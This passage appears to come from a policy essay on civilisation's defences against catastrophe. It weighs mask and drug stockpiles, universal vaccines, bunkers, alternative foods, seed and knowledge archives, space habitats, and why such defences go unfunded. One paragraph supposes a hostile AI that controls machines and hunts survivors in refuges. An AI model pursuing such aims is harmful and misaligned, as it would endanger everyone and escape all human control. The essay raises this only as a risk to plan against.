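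France claims to be better prepared. In May 2026 the prime minister's office said the state had enough masks for at least three months of an epidemic and that French factories could make 2.6 to 3.5 billion a year (Dayanc, 2026, *France says mask stock sufficient for 'at least 3 months'*). The government was reassuring the public about hantavirus at the time, and it judged factory capacity by the needs of a pandemic like Covid. Simple masks might give too little protection against a much more contagious disease.

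Medicines, unlike masks, protect only against the diseases they treat. Snyder-Beattie said that all the antibiotics made in the United States, including those for animals, would cover only about a tenth of Americans if everyone had to take them daily because of mirror bacteria. An attacker can also learn from a public inventory which treatments are missing. Governments can reasonably keep the size of their medicine stocks secret, but they have less reason to hide how many masks they have.

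### Broad vaccines

A broad vaccine trains the immune system to recognise parts of a virus that differ little between strains. It might protect against a whole family of viruses, such as all influenza viruses, including strains that have not yet appeared. Some candidates have reached human trials, but no regulator had approved a universal influenza vaccine by the end of 2025.

Broad vaccines do worse on the three tests than masks do. A researcher may be tempted to make an engineered strain to find out whether a vaccine protects against it. An attacker can also learn from a published vaccine which parts of the virus it targets, although altering those parts may weaken the virus. And the vaccine gives no protection against a different family of viruses. These are reasons to restrict some of the testing, but the vaccines are still worth pursuing because they would save many lives from natural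 influenza every year.

American vaccine policy has been erratic. In May 2025 the health department announced a $500 million programme for universal vaccines based on an older method, inactivated whole viruses. In August it began cancelling almost $500 million worth of projects on vaccines that use mRNA, the technology behind some of the first Covid vaccines.

### Refuges and bunkers

A refuge protects people by separating them from a danger until it passes. The best evidence comes from the 1918 influenza pandemic, when the governor of American Samoa quarantined ships' passengers and the territory recorded no influenza deaths during the main outbreak. In nearby Western Samoa, where a ship brought the disease ashore, about a fifth of the population died. Islands are therefore natural refuges if they close their harbours in time.

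Mirror bacteria would be harder to escape, because they might persist in soil and dust. To protect people from them, Patel and colleagues consider buildings with filtered air at slightly higher pressure than outside, so that air leaks out rather than in. People who went outside would wear fully sealed suits. Hospitals have used the same principle on a small scale. *The Four Pillars* cites David Vetter, an American boy without a working immune system who lived for 12 years in sterile rooms and plastic enclosures. Keeping thousands of buildings that clean would be harder, and the RAND study recommends only that researchers build and test prototypes.

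Switzerland and Finland have shelters, many with air filters, for most or all of their people. According to *The Four Pillars*, these shelters would hold only about 0.2 per cent of humanity, and only until the food ran out. The essay proposes a guide to help ordinary people seal a building and filter its air within two weeks. It describes the idea as speculative, and the guide would need testing before anyone relied on it.

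### Food, seeds and knowledge

Smoke from burning cities, or ash from a very large volcanic eruption, could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. The world normally stores a few months' supply of grain, which would not last long enough.

Researchers have therefore looked for foods that need little or no sunlight. Some bacteria grow on natural gas or hydrogen and produce edible protein, and factories can turn wood into sugar. Seaweed tolerates dim light and grows quickly. Jehn and colleagues (2024) modelled a rapid expansion of seaweed farming after a nuclear war and found that within 9 to 14 months it could replace about 15 per cent of the food people eat, as well as some animal feed and biofuel. Feeding people the grain now fed to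 animals would help sooner.

These estimates assume that ships, factories and trade still work, and a war might destroy them. Present capacity is also tiny. The Finnish company Solar Foods opened a factory in 2024 that can make about 160 tonnes of bacterial protein a year. At half a kilogram of dry food per person a day, that would feed fewer than 900 people.

Unlike seaweed farms, the factories are not completely free of the dual-use problem. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq made anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam, which it later described as a factory for bacterial animal feed. Inspectors can reduce this risk by visiting large fermentation plants.

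Seed archives have already proved useful in practice. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened inside a mountain in Arctic Norway in 2008, holds duplicates of more than a million seed samples from collections around the world. When the Syrian civil war cut an agricultural research centre off from its seed bank near Aleppo, the centre withdrew its duplicates in 2015, grew new plants in Lebanon and Morocco, and later returned fresh seed to the vault. The people who replanted the seeds still had land, fuel and trained staff, so this case does not show whether an archive would be enough after a collapse of civilisation.

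Nobody has run a comparable test of a knowledge archive, so the Lifeboat Foundation's estimate of how much InfoPreserver would speed up a recovery is a guess. Written instructions leave out much practical skill, for defenders as well as attackers, so an archive would be more useful if people practised the methods before storing them.

An archive can also preserve dangerous knowledge. A collection that copies everything may include a virus genome or a weapon design and keep it long after every other copy is gone. Curators can avoid this by choosing what to store. Survivors would need to know how to clean water, grow food, deliver babies and make simple tools, none of which requires knowing how to make a pathogen more contagious. Curators would have to exclude a few modern subjects, but a society able to use that material would already have recovered.

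### Space habitats

A self-sufficient settlement beyond Earth could survive almost anything that happened here, but nobody is close to building one. In the early 1990s eight people lived for two years in Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse complex in Arizona, but the oxygen fell so low that managers had to pump more in. Crews have occupied the International Space Station continuously since 2000, but they depend on deliveries from Earth.

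In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), the writer Zach Weinersmith argues that settling space won't help with threats to civilisation any time soon, unless AI becomes extraordinarily capable. A settlement that needs spare parts from Earth would last only a few months or years after Earth's factories stopped. For now, a sealed refuge on an island would cost far less, and engineers could filter the outside air.

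Large rockets also have military uses, and the ability to steer asteroids away from Earth could in principle let someone steer one towards it. These risks are small compared with the benefits of ordinary space flight, but they are another reason not to begin with space.

### Whether protection encourages risk-taking

People who feel safer may take more risks, which researchers call risk compensation. The evidence on masks is reassuring, because in the Bangladeshi trial people kept slightly further apart in the villages where more of them wore masks.

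Bunkers may be different, because the people who decide to go to war can shelter in them. The essay *Beyond Defensive Technology* warns that a country with better bunkers might start more wars, and that an enemy who fears this might attack first. The United States and the Soviet Union took a similar danger seriously when they agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

If shelters halve the deaths in a nuclear war but make war more than twice as likely, they increase the expected number of deaths. Nobody has good evidence of how much shelters change leaders' decisions. Leaders of nuclear powers already have protected command posts, so public shelters may not make them much safer. But public shelters could lead a government to expect fewer deaths among its people.

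*Beyond Defensive Technology* describes bunkers that would destroy themselves if their owners started an unjust war, but notes that organisations would be unlikely to accept such equipment. More practically, a government can build shelters slowly in peacetime, avoiding a sudden programme that might look like preparation for an attack. It can also favour protection that its rivals can have too. If every country has respirators, none of them gains much by releasing a disease, so each has less reason to do it. Snyder-Beattie calls this deterrence by denial.

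### Surveillance, unequal access and threats that last

Disease surveillance that identifies individuals could help a repressive government. Nasal swabs contain human DNA that police could try to match to a suspect. Wastewater is safer because it mixes material from many people. A law could also require laboratories to keep swabs anonymous and delete human sequences before storing the data. *Beyond Defensive Technology* makes the broader objection that defensive technology preserves whatever order exists, including a dictatorship. This objection applies much more to systems that predict unrest than to air filters, which protect dissidents as well as officials.

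Refuges raise a question of fairness because they would save very few of the people alive now. In a catastrophe that killed everybody else, a bunker for 10,000 people would reduce deaths by about one ten-thousandth of 1 per cent. The bunker's value lies almost entirely in preventing extinction, so that value depends on how much weight people give to later generations. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued in 2015 that purpose-built refuges might do little even to prevent extinction, because submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing shelters already make it hard to kill everyone. Masks and emergency food are easier to justify because they protect many people alive now.

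A refuge has little value against a danger that doesn't pass, such as an enemy that keeps looking for survivors. A hostile AI with control of machines could search for a bunker, wait outside it or follow people into space. Nobody has a convincing defence against this. Defences against disease would make a biological attack less useful to such an AI, as Snyder-Beattie points out, but they would not stop it from using other means.

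### Why these defences lack money

In the United States, nobody is clearly responsible for most of these defences. rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* explains that the group of federal agencies that plans for biological emergencies has spent most of its budget on drugs and vaccines, usually for one disease at a time. The government's programmes for advanced research do not cover air filters, far-UVC, glycol vapour or better respirators. Funding for the existing stockpile has also not kept pace with the cost of what it is supposed to hold, according to ASPR (2026), the office that runs it. The office has to replace expired drugs and may have to add as many as 13 new products by 2029.

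Political incentives also discourage stockpiling masks. Snyder-Beattie cites a Center for Global Development estimate of an even chance of a pandemic at least as bad as Covid within 25 years. At that rate, a politician serving a four-year term has about a 90 per cent chance of leaving office before one begins. In that case, the masks will have cost money every year and nobody will have used them. The Federation of American Scientists reports that many states have begun to discard the equipment they bought in 2020 as it expires.

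Private companies can't fill the gap without customers. A building's owner pays for clean air, but many of the people it protects are strangers whom the occupants would otherwise have infected. Moulange adds that academic developers often stop after publishing a tool, before anyone has checked whether defenders want it or can use it. He also cites GlaxoSmithKline, which spent 24 years on a tuberculosis vaccine and then largely set it aside for a shingles vaccine that used the same technology.

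Factories also close if orders stop after an emergency. Textile World's *New York Hands Out Chinese Masks During Wildfire Smoke Emergency* (2026) reports a complaint from American manufacturers, who say they can make about 435 million N95s a year and up to 1.5 billion in an emergency. These figures come from a trade group that wants the orders. Even the higher figure is only about 4 million a day, or one mask every 12 days for each of 50 million essential workers. Patel and colleagues think steady government purchases are the best way to keep such capacity reliable. Hospitals could use the older masks from the stockpile before they expire, which would waste less money.
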